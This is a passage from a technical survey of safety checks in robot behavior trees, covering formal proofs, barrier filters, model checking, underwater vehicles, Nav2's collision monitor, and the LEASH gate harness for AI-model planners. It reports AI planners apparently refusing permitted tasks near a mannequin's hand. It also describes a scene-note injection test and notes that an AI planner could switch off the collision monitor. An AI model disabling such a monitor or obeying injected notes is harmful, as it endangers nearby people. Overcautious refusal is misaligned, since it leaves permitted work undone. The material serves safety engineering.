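x(0) ∈ I   implies   x(t) ∉ O   for all t ≥ 0
```

where x(t) is the state at time t. A robot that never moves usually satisfies this definition, since it doesn't require the system to achieve anything. The choice of I matters as much as the choice of O. A robot skidding toward a ledge has not fallen yet, but if it is too late to brake, no tree can save it, so I must exclude that state.

### A safe sequence with an arbitrary task

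The main result about motion comes from Colledanchise and Ögren, in *How Behavior Trees Modularize Robustness and Safety in Hybrid Systems*. It concerns a sequence of two subtrees:

```
Sequence
    T1: steer away from danger
    T2: do the task
```

The lemma requires T1 to be safeguarding, which means that from every state within a distance d of its success region S1, it can bring the system back to S1 in finite time without touching the forbidden region O1. T2 can be "an arbitrary BT" as long as each tick changes the state by less than d. If both conditions hold and the system starts in I1, the region of allowed starting states for T1, then "the composition T0 = Sequence(T1,T2) is Safe with respect to O1 and ...".

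The proof assumes that the system is safe while T1 is running. Once the state is in S1, T1 returns Success and T2 runs. T2 may eventually take the state out of S1, but the state moves less than d in a tick, so it lands in the margin around S1. On the next tick, T1 runs again from a state it can handle. The system therefore cannot reach O1.

The argument doesn't depend on what T2 does, so T2 can be a branch that a language model has just written, or one full of bugs. But the sequence has to be reactive, because one with memory would not tick T1 again after its first success.

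#### A robot near an edge

Suppose a robot works on a loading dock, and x is its distance from the edge in meters. The forbidden region is x ≤ 0. The safety subtree returns Success if x is at least 1, and otherwise backs the robot away from the edge by 0.1 m per tick. The root ticks ten times a second and the robot's top speed is 2 m/s, so the task can move it at most 0.2 m per tick. For now, suppose the robot can stop and reverse instantly.

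The worst possible task drives the robot straight at the edge. Starting at 1.3 m, the robot moves to 1.1 m and then to 0.9 m, where the safety subtree takes over and backs it up to 1.0 m. The task then drives it to 0.8 m, and the safety subtree takes two ticks to return it to 1.0 m. The robot then chatters between 0.8 m and 1.0 m and never gets closer. No other task can do worse, because the robot is at least 1.0 m from the edge whenever the task has control, and it moves at most 0.2 m before the next check.

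In this model the safety subtree works from any positive distance, so the margin d can be anything below 1 m. If the root ticked only once every 0.6 s, the task could move the robot 1.2 m between ticks. The lemma would no longer apply, and a robot 1.0 m from the edge could go over it before the next check.

A real robot can't reverse instantly, so its state has to include its speed. If it brakes at 2 m/s², it needs 2²/(2 × 2) = 1 m to stop from full speed. With a threshold of 1 m, it can be only 0.8 m from the edge when it starts to brake and fall off, even though the proof for the simpler model was correct. A threshold of 1.3 m works, because the robot is then at least 1.1 m from the edge when it starts to brake.

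#### A robot that must not run out of power

In an example from Colledanchise and Ögren, a robot's state is its distance from the charger, up to 100 units, and its battery charge in percent. When the charge falls to 20%, the safety subtree drives the robot toward the charger, using 0.1% per unit of distance, so the longest trip uses 10%. If the task changes the state by less than 5 in one tick, at least 15% remains when the safety subtree takes over, and the robot arrives with at least 5%.

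The result also applies to the whole tree of a humanoid robot that takes commands from users and plays a ball game. With this tree, the battery never runs out as long as the robot stays within 100 units of the charger and no single tick uses too much charge. The proof doesn't require analyzing the ball game.

The delivery robot's street is a harder case because the state includes the cars, which the robot's safety subtree does not control. No subtree is safeguarding when the robot is in the middle of the road and a car is 2 s away. The gate at the curb has to exclude such states before the engineer can use the lemma.

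### A neural network inside a guarded tree

A neural network may control a machine more efficiently than a hand-designed controller, but its designers can seldom guarantee what it will do in every state. Sprague and Ögren (2018), in *Adding Neural Network Controllers to Behavior Trees without Destroying Performance Guarantees*, surround the network with controllers that do have guarantees:

```
Sequence
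    Safety controller
    Fallback
        Running cost too high?        (condition)
        Neural network controller
    Model-based controller
```

The safety controller comes first, as T1 does in the lemma. If the system is safe, the fallback's condition checks whether a cost, such as the time used so far, is too high. While the cost is acceptable, the condition fails and the network runs. Once the cost is too high, the condition returns Success, so the fallback succeeds and the sequence moves on to the model-based controller. This controller may be slower or use more energy, but its designers have proved that it reaches the goal. If the network reaches the goal before the cost is too high, the model-based controller takes over and keeps the system there.

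Sprague and Ögren prove both that the system stays out of the forbidden region and that it reaches the goal within

```
T + τ1 + τ5
```

where T is the time by which the cost becomes too high, τ1 is the longest the safety controller needs, and τ5 is the longest the model-based controller needs. The network may waste time, but only up to T.

For the second guarantee, the safety controller must return Success only at the goal or in states from which the model-based controller can reach it. Otherwise the two controllers could work against each other forever. Because this set of states can be hard to calculate, Sprague and Ögren also give a version with two regions. The safety controller hands over control only after the system reaches the smaller region and takes over again only when the system leaves the larger one. The same kind of hysteresis keeps a robot from returning to its charger every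 few seconds.

The example is a cart on a track that has to swing a pole upright by moving back and forth. The network has three hidden layers of 50 units and learned from 354,918 examples of optimal control. It may run only in the middle half of the track, and only below the speed at which full braking from the edge of that region would stop the cart right at the end of the track. If the track extends a distance y to each side of the center and the maximum acceleration is u, that speed is √(uy). For instance, if y = 8 m and u = 2 m/s², the limit is 4 m/s. At that speed the cart needs 4²/(2 × 2) = 4 m to stop, which is the length of track left on each side of the middle half.

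Engineers can retrain or replace the network without redoing the proof, since the proof doesn't depend on how well the network performs. It does require that the safety controller can rescue the system from every state outside the forbidden region, so that region has to include states where it is already too late to brake. Sprague and Ögren also treat switching as instantaneous, so a tree that ticks ten times a second needs an extra margin for the movement between ticks.

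### Adjusting a command instead of blocking it

A safety gate either allows an action or blocks it. A control barrier function makes it possible to adjust the command instead. The engineer chooses a function h of the state that is zero or positive in the safe set and negative outside it. The controller may then use only commands that satisfy

```
dh/dt ≥ −α(h)
```

Here dh/dt is the rate at which h changes, and α is a function that is zero at h = 0 and increases with h. The system may approach the boundary quickly when h is large, but the permitted speed falls as h shrinks, and at h = 0 the system may not cross the boundary. A system that starts in the safe set and always obeys the condition stays there.

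On the loading dock, let h = x − 0.5, so that the robot has to stay half a meter from the edge, and let α(h) = h. If the robot approaches the edge at speed v, then dh/dt = −v, so the condition becomes v ≤ h, with v in m/s and h in meters. A barrier filter takes the command from the task and replaces it with the closest command that satisfies the condition. If the task asks for 2 m/s toward the edge, the results are:

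| Distance from the edge | Gate with a 1.3 m threshold | Barrier filter |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m | 2 m/s | 2 m/s |
| 2.0 m | 2 m/s | 1.5 m/s |
| 1.5 m | 2 m/s | 1 m/s |
| 1.2 m | Blocked | 0.7 m/s |
| 0.7 m | Blocked | 0.2 m/s |

The filter starts slowing the robot earlier than the gate does, but still lets it work at 0.7 m. The filter also avoids chattering because it changes the speed gradually.

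The choice of α has to suit the robot's brakes. With α(h) = h, the filter never requires more than 2 m/s² of braking, which this robot can manage. With α(h) = 3h, the robot keeps its full speed until h is 0.67 m, and the filter then requires 6 m/s². The robot can't brake that hard, so it overshoots the boundary by about 33 cm.

Barrier filters work only for commands that can vary by degrees, such as a wheel's speed. They don't suit a forbidden payment, since it makes no sense to send half of it. A filter also doesn't signal to the tree that anything is wrong. When a gate fails, the tree can start a recovery, but when a filter slows a robot to a crawl, the action keeps returning Running. The engineer can detect this by putting a time limit on the action.

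### Barrier functions in a behavior tree

Özkahraman and Ögren (2020), in *Combining Control Barrier Functions and Behavior Trees for Multi-Agent Underwater Coverage Missions*, use the tree to decide which barriers apply at each moment. Their underwater vehicles survey the seabed with a tree of this form:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Safe from collisions?
        Avoid collisions
    Fallback
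        Can reach the charger?
        Recharge
    Fallback
        Connected to another vehicle?
        Rendezvous
    Fallback
        Survey complete?
        Survey the seabed
```

In an ordinary reactive tree, a vehicle might switch repeatedly between the survey, which takes it out of radio range, and "Rendezvous", which brings it back. Özkahraman and Ögren express each condition as h ≥ 0. Whenever an action runs, all the conditions to its left hold, and a barrier filter adjusts the action's commands so that those conditions continue to hold. The vehicle therefore turns during the survey before it loses contact.

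A gated tree will provably reach a state where all its conditions hold together if no two of them conflict and each action makes steady progress toward its own condition. If each of the N conditions takes at most time T to achieve, achieving all of them takes at most NT, because no later action undoes an earlier result.

Conditions often conflict, though. A vehicle may have to go north to continue the survey and south to stay within reach of its charger. The filter then drops constraints from the lowest priority upward until at least one command satisfies the rest. In a small simulation, a vehicle had to reach a goal while avoiding collisions, saving enough charge and, if possible, keeping a generous distance from an obstacle. A version that always kept the generous distance ran out of charge on the detour. A tree without barriers kept entering and leaving the area around the obstacle and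 also ran out. With the combined method, the vehicle kept its distance until it risked running out of charge, then cut through the area and reached the goal.

A simulation of a full mission included unknown obstacles and three vehicles, one of which started with only 30% charge. That vehicle left the group to recharge, which broke its connection, and later rejoined. When the other two went to recharge, it had to follow them to stay in range, even though it was trying to survey. The group finished the mission.

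Once the method drops a constraint, it no longer guarantees that the constraint holds, so any rule that must always hold has to come before every preference. If no command satisfies even the first rule, the tree needs a planned response, such as an emergency stop.

### Checking every state of the tree's logic

Model checking tests a rule against every state that a model can reach. In BehaVerify, a tool from Serbinowska and colleagues, the user writes the tree, its environment and the rules in one file. The tool translates the file for a model checker called nuXmv, which either confirms a rule or returns a run that breaks it.

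The rules can concern what must happen or only what can happen. In one example, a drone on a grid moves in a random direction at each tick. The model checker rejects the rule that the drone always eventually reaches its goal, because the drone might fly back and forth forever. It confirms that the drone can reach the goal from any state.

BehaVerify calculates the result of a whole tick at once, rather than counting every visit to a node as a separate step, which may need more than 100 steps per tick for a tree of 100 nodes. On a test tree with 263 nodes, this cut the time to check one type of rule from 53 s to 0.11 s. The step-by-step version timed out after five minutes on 519 nodes, while the whole-tick version handled 2,055 nodes in 2.2 s. A second type of rule took 154 s on the 2,055-node tree. Serbinowska and colleagues had demonstrated their 2022 version on a model with just over 100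 nodes.

The number of nodes is not the main difficulty, because the number of possible states depends on the variables and how many values each can take. A drone that can be at any of 61 × 61 positions and 81 heights already has about 300,000 possible locations. Serbinowska and colleagues checked such a drone, along with a smaller one on a 10 × 10 grid with 22 obstacles, where a neural network chose each move:

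| Model | Rule | Result | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drone tree with memory nodes | Height stays within limits | Holds | 87 s |
| Same task, rewritten without memory nodes | Height stays within limits | Holds | 0.5 s |
| Grid drone, network with 100% training accuracy | Never enters an obstacle | Holds | 0.9 s |
| Same network | Always reaches a goal that is not inside an obstacle | Holds | 9 s |
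| Grid drone, network with 99.95% training accuracy | Never enters an obstacle | Holds | 1 s |
| Same network | Always reaches a goal that is not inside an obstacle | Fails | 33 s |

The drone tree with memory nodes also had a fault. Its designers wanted the drone to land whenever the battery became critical. But if the battery was low but not yet critical, the drone started flying to another location, and the sequence remembered this step. If the battery then became critical, the sequence resumed the flight without repeating the battery check, so the drone didn't land. An earlier verification project had used the same example without finding the fault, because none of its rules covered the battery.

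For the grid drone, BehaVerify ran the network on all 10,000 combinations of position and goal and stored the answers in a table, so the results are exact for these networks. Sprague and Ögren's proof, by contrast, doesn't use any information about what the network does. The less accurate network made the drone stop short of some goals, which would be hard to predict from its accuracy score. A table isn't practical for a network that reads camera images, because there are far too many possible images. BehaVerify has other methods for larger inputs, but these tests didn't use them.

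These times are short enough to check some newly generated trees while a robot waits at the curb. Another approach is to generate the tree from the rules so that it satisfies them. *Correct-by-Construction Behavior Tree Synthesis from Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2026) does this with rules about measurements over time, such as "stay at least 3 m from the wall for the next 10 s". The paper leaves replanning in unknown environments to future work.

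### Proving that each step preserves a rule

A proof can cover any number of states at once, without exploring them as a model checker does. *Verifying Safety of Behaviour Trees in Event-B* uses Event-B, a formal language in which the engineer describes every event that can change the system. To prove that a rule always holds, the engineer shows that it holds at the start and that no event can break it. The paper already describes the rules for ticking sequences and fallbacks, so an engineer with a new tree only has to add its layout, conditions and actions. The paper doesn't cover parallel nodes or decorators.

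The paper's example is a four-node tree for a robot that starts 10 m from a wall and must always stay at least 3 m away. If the robot is at least 5 m away, it moves 1 m closer. The rule holds because a robot that moves only from 5 m or more ends up at 4 m or more. The paper doesn't report how long the proof took. The paper assumes that each move happens instantly and never fails. If a real robot rolled another 2 m after its last move, it would end up 2 m from the wall and break the rule.

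### Searching industrial trees for faults

Köckemann and colleagues check a narrower kind of rule on much larger trees. Their software looks for nodes that can run before their data is ready. It gives a planning program this fault as its goal, so any plan the program finds is a sequence of successes and failures that leads to the fault.

The software checks one requirement at a time. Before each check, it simplifies the tree by replacing each branch that neither supplies nor uses the data in question with a single leaf that can succeed or fail. In tests on 2,400 randomly generated trees, the largest with more than 3,000 nodes, almost every check took less than a second. On average, preparing the problem took 0.09 s and solving it took 0.02 s.

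The software found some minor cases of missing data in Magazino's own trees, which several hundred warehouse robots were using every day. Köckemann and colleagues report that such faults can go unnoticed for days or weeks because they often lie in branches that run only in unusual situations. Recovery subtrees are branches of this kind.

The method could also find some missing gates. An engineer can treat a successful "Road clear?" check as data that every crossing action needs. In the tree where a failed check sent the robot across mid-block, the planner would find that the crossing can start without its data when the check fails. But data stays available once a node has supplied it, so this test would miss a car that appears after the check has passed. The planner also lets every leaf succeed or fail freely, so it may report a sequence that could never happen in the real world.

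### What the proofs leave out

The proofs about motion use the true state, but a robot has only its sensor readings. If the robot on the loading dock measures its distance with an error of up to 0.3 m, raising the threshold from 1.3 m to 1.6 m restores the guarantee. If the error has no limit, as when a laser passes through a glass door, raising the threshold cannot restore it. In a model checker, the user can let a simulated sensor give a wrong reading at any tick. The rule "never cross in front of a car" will then correctly fail for any tree that relies on that sensor alone.

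The model of the motion can be wrong too. If the dock is wet and the robot brakes at 1 m/s² instead of 2, it needs 2 m to stop, so the 1.3 m threshold is too short to keep it from falling off the edge. Even published models contain mistakes. In Özkahraman and Ögren's paper, a vehicle uses k units of charge per unit of distance, so a trip of length D needs kD. But the printed condition for reaching the charger requires only D/k plus a margin. With k = 2 and D = 30, the vehicle needs 60 units of charge, but the condition requires only 15 plus the margin. The filter would maintain this condition and still let the vehicle go too far to return.

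The timing in the model may also differ from the robot's. In BehaVerify's model, every node returns immediately and the surroundings change only between ticks. The model also follows the Python library PyTrees, in which a plain sequence is reactive. A property proved this way may not hold if the tree runs under the plain `Sequence` of BehaviorTree.CPP, which is not reactive. BehaVerify reduces this risk by generating Python code from the same file that it checks.

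A proof covers only the rules someone wrote, as the drone's battery fault shows, and a written rule may not express what its author meant. Sprague and Ögren's forbidden region, as printed, contains only states where the cart is both past the end of the track and above the speed limit, so a cart that rolled slowly off the end would not count as unsafe. This is probably a slip in the notation. A reader can spot it in a short formula, but it would be much harder to spot among hundreds of rules.

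Engineers can watch for some of these problems while the system runs. BehaVerify can generate monitors that sit in the leaves of a tree and detect, for example, that the tree has stopped making progress. *Verification of Behavior Trees with Contingency Monitors* (2024) covers checking trees that contain such monitors. A monitor on the loading dock could measure the robot's actual deceleration when it brakes and reduce its top speed as soon as that fell below the 2 m/s² assumed in the proof.

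## Gated control in robots

An underwater vehicle that breaks down at depth may be impossible to recover, so its engineers have a strong reason to put safety checks first in the tree. ROS 2's navigation software, which is used on robots that drive among people, runs its most urgent check outside the tree. For robot arms controlled by general-purpose AI models, researchers have kept safety checks as preconditions on actions but no longer use a behavior tree.

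### Underwater vehicles

Operators cannot steer a submerged vehicle by remote control, because the link through the water has a short range and carries very little data. These vehicles often work where few ships go, so recovering a broken one is difficult and expensive. The University of Gothenburg lost its vehicle Ran under the floating glaciers of Antarctica in January 2024, according to Marine Technology News' *AI is Boosting Operational Autonomy* (2025). Iovino and colleagues point out that reliability matters here more to save the vehicle than to protect bystanders.

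Sprague, Özkahraman and colleagues (2018), in *Improving the Modularity of AUV Control Systems using Behaviour Trees*, proposed a tree for survey missions that looks roughly like this:

```
Sequence
    Fallback
        Safe?
        Drop a weight and surface
    Fallback
        Command to continue received?
        Prepare the vehicle
    Fallback
        Mission up to date?
        Update the mission
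    Fallback
        Mission complete?
        Carry out the mission
    Surface and switch off the instruments
```

"Safe?" checks that the vehicle can climb and dive, its propeller and other actuators work, it has no leak, and it is above its maximum depth. If any check fails, even hours into a survey, the vehicle drops a weight and heads for the surface. The second fallback delays the survey until an operator sends a command by sound, which gives people time to monitor the vehicle before the riskiest part.

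A leak also sets a "Mission aborted" flag, which stays set. As the vehicle rises, the water pressure falls and the leak may stop. Without the flag, "Safe?" would then pass and the vehicle would return to the depth where it leaked. The flag is an extreme form of hysteresis, because the mission never resumes on its own, even if the leak sensor gave a false alarm.

Sprague and colleagues traced two missions through the tree on paper, one without faults and one in which a leak appears on the way to a waypoint. They did not run the tree on a vehicle or in a simulator. A paper trace can show that the tick goes to the right branch, but not that the leak sensor works or that the vehicle floats up with a stuck propeller.

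The tree also depends on the surface being a safe state. It usually is in open water, but a vehicle that drops its weight under an ice shelf ends up pinned against the ice. Sprague and colleagues note that missions under ice need more complex responses, which their tree doesn't include. *Enabling Under Ice Glider Operations* (Wang, 2026) describes a glider with an additional controller that responds to faults under the ice and accounts for the extent of the ice when planning where to surface. The glider has made short trips under the ice during a long deployment in the Weddell Sea.

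#### From paper to the sea

Britain's National Oceanography Centre built a behavior tree into its Autosub Long Range 1500, a vehicle designed for voyages of several months. A sister vehicle for shorter trips carries duplicates of all its critical components, according to *OCEANIDS* by Furlong, Marlow and colleagues. The long-range vehicle doesn't have enough energy for duplicates, so it must rely mainly on software for safety.

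Some of that software runs outside the tree. A health monitor checks the vehicle's pitch, roll, depth and height above the seabed, and whether the vehicle is still inside a permitted area. When a value passes its limit, the monitor notifies the tree, which changes the plan or aborts the mission. In the later version that Phillips (2023) describes, the tree can make the vehicle surface, stop or abort. Obstacle avoidance runs in a layer below the tree and adjusts each maneuver before it reaches the controllers.

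In May 2022 the vehicle left Plymouth on a five-week voyage of about 2,000 km, to the edge of the continental shelf and back, with no ship alongside. Once it was more than 60 nautical miles from the Isles of Scilly, only a large ocean-going ship could have rescued it. Before the launch, the team ran the 43 most complex missions in a simulator, which helped them find incorrect timeouts in the mission scripts. A leak or depth check would not catch this kind of mistake.

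Engineers also have to cause faults on purpose, because a voyage tests a leak check only if something leaks. Choi and Jung (2025), in *Dynamic Mission Planning Framework for Collaborative Underwater Operations Using Behavior Trees*, simulated this with a vehicle that has to dock with a moving submarine. The mission's first check, which they call a "safety gate", requires, among other things, at least 30% battery charge, a height of at least 1 m above the seabed and a depth of at most 300 m. When the battery fell below 30%, the vehicle abandoned its remaining waypoints and docked.

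That was the only fault they report testing. The simulated sea was 50 m deep, so the check on the 300 m limit could never fail. The gate also accepts navigation data up to 30 s old. At 1 m/s, a vehicle travels 30 m in that time, which is a long way to go without new data when it has only 1 m of clearance.

The battery condition, `BatterySufficient`, oddly returns Success when the charge is too low, which ends the mission branch with Success. The rest of the tree therefore receives the same status whether the vehicle finished or abandoned its mission. This is harmless here because the vehicle docks next in both cases, but if an engineer added a step such as "report mission complete", the vehicle would also report abandoned missions as complete.

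### The default tree in Navigation2

In simplified form, the default tree of Nav2 (short for Navigation2) is:

```
Recovery node (up to 6 retries)
    Pipeline sequence
        Plan a path         (once a second)
        Follow the path
    Round robin
        Clear both maps
        Spin 90°
        Wait 5 s
        Back up 30 cm
```

The maps are grids that record where the robot has detected obstacles. The planner uses a map of the whole area, and the program that follows the path uses a map of the robot's surroundings. If planning or following fails, the tree first clears the map used for that step and tries the step again. If this doesn't help, the recovery node moves on to the round robin, which runs the next recovery in its list each time. After a recovery succeeds, the robot resumes navigating. A robot that remains stuck clears its maps, spins, waits and backs up, then clears and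 spins again before the tree gives up.

The tree's conditions are task preconditions. One tests whether a recovery could fix the reported error. Another, near the goal, tests whether the current path is still valid, so that a needless new plan doesn't make the robot loop around. Nav2's *Detailed Behavior Tree Walkthrough* explains that path following doesn't typically have such a condition, and the robot starts driving as soon as it has a path. The tree also doesn't check for people before the robot spins or reverses.

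Clearing the map removes false obstacles left by sensor errors, but it also removes real ones that the sensors cannot currently detect, such as a low pallet that is now too close for the scanner. Any gate that checks the map for obstacles would then pass even though the pallet is still there.

### A collision monitor outside the tree

Nav2's main protection against sudden obstacles is the collision monitor, a separate program between the navigation software and the motors. As Nav2's *Collision Monitor* explains, the program filters the speed commands on their way to the motors. It compares the latest sensor readings with zones around the robot and passes on the original speed, a lower one or zero. Engineers can choose among four kinds of zone:

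| Zone | Effect when enough obstacle points appear |
|---|---|
| Stop | The robot stops until the obstacles are gone |
| Slowdown | The robot drives at a set share of its speed |
| Limit | The robot stays below a set speed |
| Approach | The robot slows enough to stay a set time away from a collision |

If several zones trigger at once, the strictest one applies. The sample configuration has a stop zone with a radius of 30 cm and a slowdown zone that reaches 1 m ahead and cuts the speed to 30%. With only these two zones, a robot moving at 1 m/s would slow to 0.3 m/s when a wall is 1 m away and stop when it is 30 cm away.

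The monitor reads the sensors directly rather than the maps, so it is faster, and clearing the maps doesn't affect it. An engineer can connect it to a map instead, but Nav2 warns against doing so carelessly.

A circular stop zone blocks movement in every direction. If the recovery's commands also pass through the monitor, a robot with a box 25 cm in front of it cannot back away. Nav2 addresses this by choosing the zone according to the commanded movement. In the sample configuration, the zone for driving forward reaches 35 cm ahead, while the zone for reversing reaches only 20 cm ahead but 35 cm behind. The robot can then reverse away from the box, as long as nothing is behind it.

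#### What the monitor adds to the tree

A tree can choose another route, while the monitor can only slow or stop the robot. But the monitor still works if an engineer forgot a gate, the planner produced a bad branch, or the tree is waiting for a slow action to halt. The lemma about a safe sequence gives a similar guarantee for an arbitrary task only if the tree around that task is correct, whereas a fault in the tree matters much less with the monitor.

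The drawback of this separation is that, by default, the monitor doesn't publish which zone has triggered. The tree may detect only that the robot has stopped making progress, and it then starts recoveries without information about the cause. Engineers can turn on that message or use Nav2's collision detector, a related program that reports obstacles without changing the robot's speed. A condition in the tree could use either one to make the robot wait for a pedestrian to pass instead of spinning on the spot.

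The monitor isn't fully independent of the tree, though. Nav2's *ToggleCollisionMonitor* describes a tree node that switches the monitor off and on. For example, a robot in its charging dock has the dock inside its stop zone and couldn't leave with the monitor on. But if the tree interrupts the undocking branch while the monitor is off, the robot drives away unprotected. A planner that rewrites the tree might also switch off the monitor to get a stuck robot moving. The toggle is itself a risky action and should have a gate, such as one that passes only at the dock, and the halt routine should switch the monitor back on.

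The monitor and the tree may also share a computer and sensors, so one failure can disable both. According to Nav2, the monitor has no hard real-time safety certification. It imitates in ordinary software what certified laser scanners and motor controllers do in industrial robots. For a heavy robot among people, the monitor can therefore at best supplement certified hardware.

#### A health check in a working tree

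Engineers can add gates to Nav2's tree themselves. In Alliander's *Nav2*, documentation from 2025, the Dutch electricity grid operator describes a version with a health check in front of path following:

```
ReactiveSequence
    IsSystemHealthy
    FollowPath
```

The `IsSystemHealthy` check is meant to pause the vehicle when its GPS signal is too weak. If it returns Failure, however, the tick goes to the recovery branches, which may clear maps, spin the vehicle or back it up. None of these actions restores the GPS signal. The branches first test whether a recovery would help, so the outcome depends on how that test treats a failure that neither the planner nor the path follower reported. Returning Running while the signal is weak would make the vehicle wait, but it would break the convention that conditions never return Running.

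### LEASH: gates for robots run by AI models

General-purpose AI models can now control a robot arm directly. The model receives an instruction and camera images, and proposes one movement or skill after another. Since nobody writes the branches in advance, there is no tree in which to place a check. Zhu and colleagues instead put gates between the arm and the model, which they call the planner. Their system, LEASH (Lease-Enforced Agentic Safety Harness), dates from November 2026 and has three gates:

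| Gate | When it checks | Score needed | Result of a rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task gate | Before planning starts on an instruction | Above 0.5 | The task ends |
| Action gate | Before each movement or skill | Above 0.5 | The planner proposes something else |
| Commit gate | Before the gripper opens or pours during a skill | Above 0.3 | The operation stays blocked, and the planner chooses another action or ends the task |

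By default, a fast model called Jev produces the scores. It receives the current images, the robot's state, the last five actions and a written safety policy of 13 rules, which the planner also receives. The name LEASH refers to leases, because the planner has no standing permission to move the arm and each approval covers only the current task, action or operation.

The commit gate exists because a skill can take a long time. Suppose the action gate approves a skill that carries a dumbbell to a laundry basket and lets go. If a cat jumps into the basket on the way, the release becomes dangerous even though the earlier approval was correct. The robot pauses before it opens the gripper, and the commit gate checks new images. The delivery robot's street crossing had the same problem, but LEASH repeats the check at selected moments instead of on every tick. Each check takes about 1.5 to 2 s.

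Only the task gate may end a task directly. Jev answers quickly but reasons less well than the planner, so Zhu and colleagues let the planner make any later decision to stop. If the action gate wrongly blocks an action, the planner has to propose another, but the task can continue. The planner receives only the rejection, without the score or a reason.

The commit gate's threshold is surprisingly low. A release with a score of 0.4 goes ahead but a movement with the same score does not, even though dropping a phone is harder to undo than a movement. The scores may not be comparable between gates, and the skill has already passed the action gate. Still, an engineer who adopts LEASH should measure how often this gate misses dangers before copying the threshold.

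### Harm rates with and without the gates

Zhu and colleagues also built a benchmark, RoboRisk, with 92 simulated tasks and 13 on a physical arm. The tasks fall into five categories:

| Category | Example |
|---|---|
| Task-level refusal | The user asks the robot to put a phone in water |
| Plan repair | A laptop lies on the direct path of a cup of water |
| Execution-time hazard | A hand enters the basket while the robot is carrying a knife to it |
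| Injection | A note in the scene tells the robot to hand someone a knife |
| Sequential memory | The user mentions an allergy and later asks for food that contains the allergen |

Human reviewers labeled each run. Harm includes situations likely to cause damage, so carrying milk over a power strip counts even if nothing spills. A run is a safe success if the robot did what the situation called for, which in the first category means refusing.

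The simulation results come from 276 runs per setting, three for each task:

| Planner | Harm without LEASH | Harm with LEASH | Safe success without | Safe success with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 11.23% | 0% | 78.99% | 80.80% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 18.48% | 1.45% | 72.10% | 78.62% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 61.23% | 12.68% | 23.19% | 51.09% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 9.06% | 5.80% | 75.00% | 79.71% |

The harm rate fell for every planner, but the rise in safe successes somewhat overstates LEASH's benefit. With GPT-6 Astra, correct refusals rose from 77 of 87 to all 87, but safe successes in the other four categories together fell slightly, from 141 to 136 of 189 runs.

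In the 63 plan repair runs, GPT-6 Astra caused harm in 20 without LEASH and in none with it, but safe successes rose only from 36 to 38. In most of the runs that LEASH made safe, the robot didn't finish the job. When Zhu and colleagues replaced Jev with GPT-6 Luna as the judge, safe successes rose to 55, still without harm. Luna took about 12 s per check, however, so faster gates currently leave more tasks unfinished.

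The Dream API, a robot-control service tested in 39 runs on a smaller set of tasks, also caused no harm, but only 28.2% of its runs were safe successes.

LEASH lengthened the average run for GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol by only 1.66%, from 245.21 s to 249.28 s. Ten checks at 1.5 to 2 s each would add 15 to 20 s, so the rest of the average run must have taken less time, perhaps because the task gate ended some runs early.

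#### The physical arm

On the physical arm, each planner did the 13 tasks once in each setting:

| Planner | Harmful runs without LEASH | Harmful runs with LEASH |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 2 | 0 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 5 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 3 | 0 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 2 | 0 |
| Grok 4.7 | 10 | 5 |

Thirteen runs without harm are weak evidence about any one planner. A planner with a true harm rate of 21% would still complete 13 independent runs without harm about 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound on the harm rate is about 21%. If LEASH had no effect on GPT-6 Astra and its true rate stayed at 2 in 13, it would have an 11% chance of completing all 13 runs without harm. The evidence is stronger for the four planners combined, which had 12 harmful runs out of 52 before LEASH and none after.

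Despite the clean results, none of these four planners completed either of two tasks near a person, with or without LEASH. One was to move a cleaver around a hand, and the other was to place a knife near a person's hand. A mannequin's arm stood in for the person, and when the researchers replaced it with a phone or a power strip, the same models started at once. In simulation, GPT-6 Astra without LEASH had safely completed 30 of 36 similar tasks. Zhu and colleagues suspect that built-in safety rules make the models overcautious around people when the models control a physical robot.

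### How much of the improvement came from the gates

LEASH adds both the gates and the written policy. The planners without LEASH received no policy, so the experiment cannot separate the effect of blocking bad actions from the effect of telling the planner which actions are bad.

Judging by the logs, the policy seems to have prevented much of the harm when the planner was strong. In one test, OpenAI's Decisions API replaced Jev as the judge, and the task gate blocked only 4 of the 87 requests that the robot should have refused. GPT-6 Astra still caused no harm on those requests, compared with ten harmful runs without LEASH. The task gate could have prevented at most four of those ten. The policy probably prevented most of the rest, although the action gate may have stopped some.

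Zhu and colleagues also report that over 99.9% of the actions and operations that the gates approved for the two strongest planners were safe. This doesn't show that the gates are good at blocking harmful proposals, because a gate that approved everything would score nearly as well with a planner that seldom makes them. The share of harmful proposals that the gates blocked would be more useful, but nobody can calculate it from these logs, since the robot never carried out the blocked proposals and they have no labels.

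Zhu and colleagues argue that testing every component separately would take thousands of extra runs. But the most important comparison, GPT-6 Astra with the policy and no gates, would take only 276. At their average time and estimated cost per run, those runs would take about 19 hours of robot time in simulation and $220, plus the work of labeling the results.

Weaker planners are a harder test of the gates because they propose more harmful actions. With GPT-6 Luna as the planner, 25 to 33 unsafe actions got past the action gate, depending on the judge, compared with 13 for Gemini 4 Argon. Gemini's harm rate on execution-time hazards did not improve, with 8 harmful runs out of 45 before and 9 after. The commit gate covers only gripper openings and pouring, so if a hand appears under a moving knife, no gate checks again until the robot starts another action or tries to release the knife.

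Some of the harm came from faulty movement rather than bad decisions. Grok 4.7 struck the tabletop and hit the camera on the arm's wrist, and GPT-6 Luna knocked over objects and collided with people in simulation. GPT-6 Luna moved the physical arm so unpredictably in early trials that the researchers excluded it from the main test. A gate that approves "move the cup to the left" checks the proposed action, which may be safe even if the arm then swings into the table. Preventing such collisions requires a layer closer to the motors, such as a limit on speed and force or a barrier filter. Nav2's collision monitor provides this layer for wheeled robots.

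## Gated trees in autonomous driving

Long before they sell a car, carmakers have to analyze how its electronics can fail, so engineers can take many of a self-driving car's safety checks from existing documents. In 2024 a team partly funded by Renault turned such an analysis into a behavior tree and tested it in a real car. In two projects from 2026 a language model writes the tree instead, and in one of them it also decides where the safety gates go. Both have run only in simulation.

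### Turning a fault tree into a behavior tree

*Behavior Trees in Functional Safety Supervisors for Autonomous Vehicles* (Conejo, Puig and colleagues, 2024) describes a supervisor built for an autonomous Renault Mégane. The supervisor is a separate program that monitors the driving software and takes over when it detects a fault. Its design follows ISO 26262, the standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in production cars.

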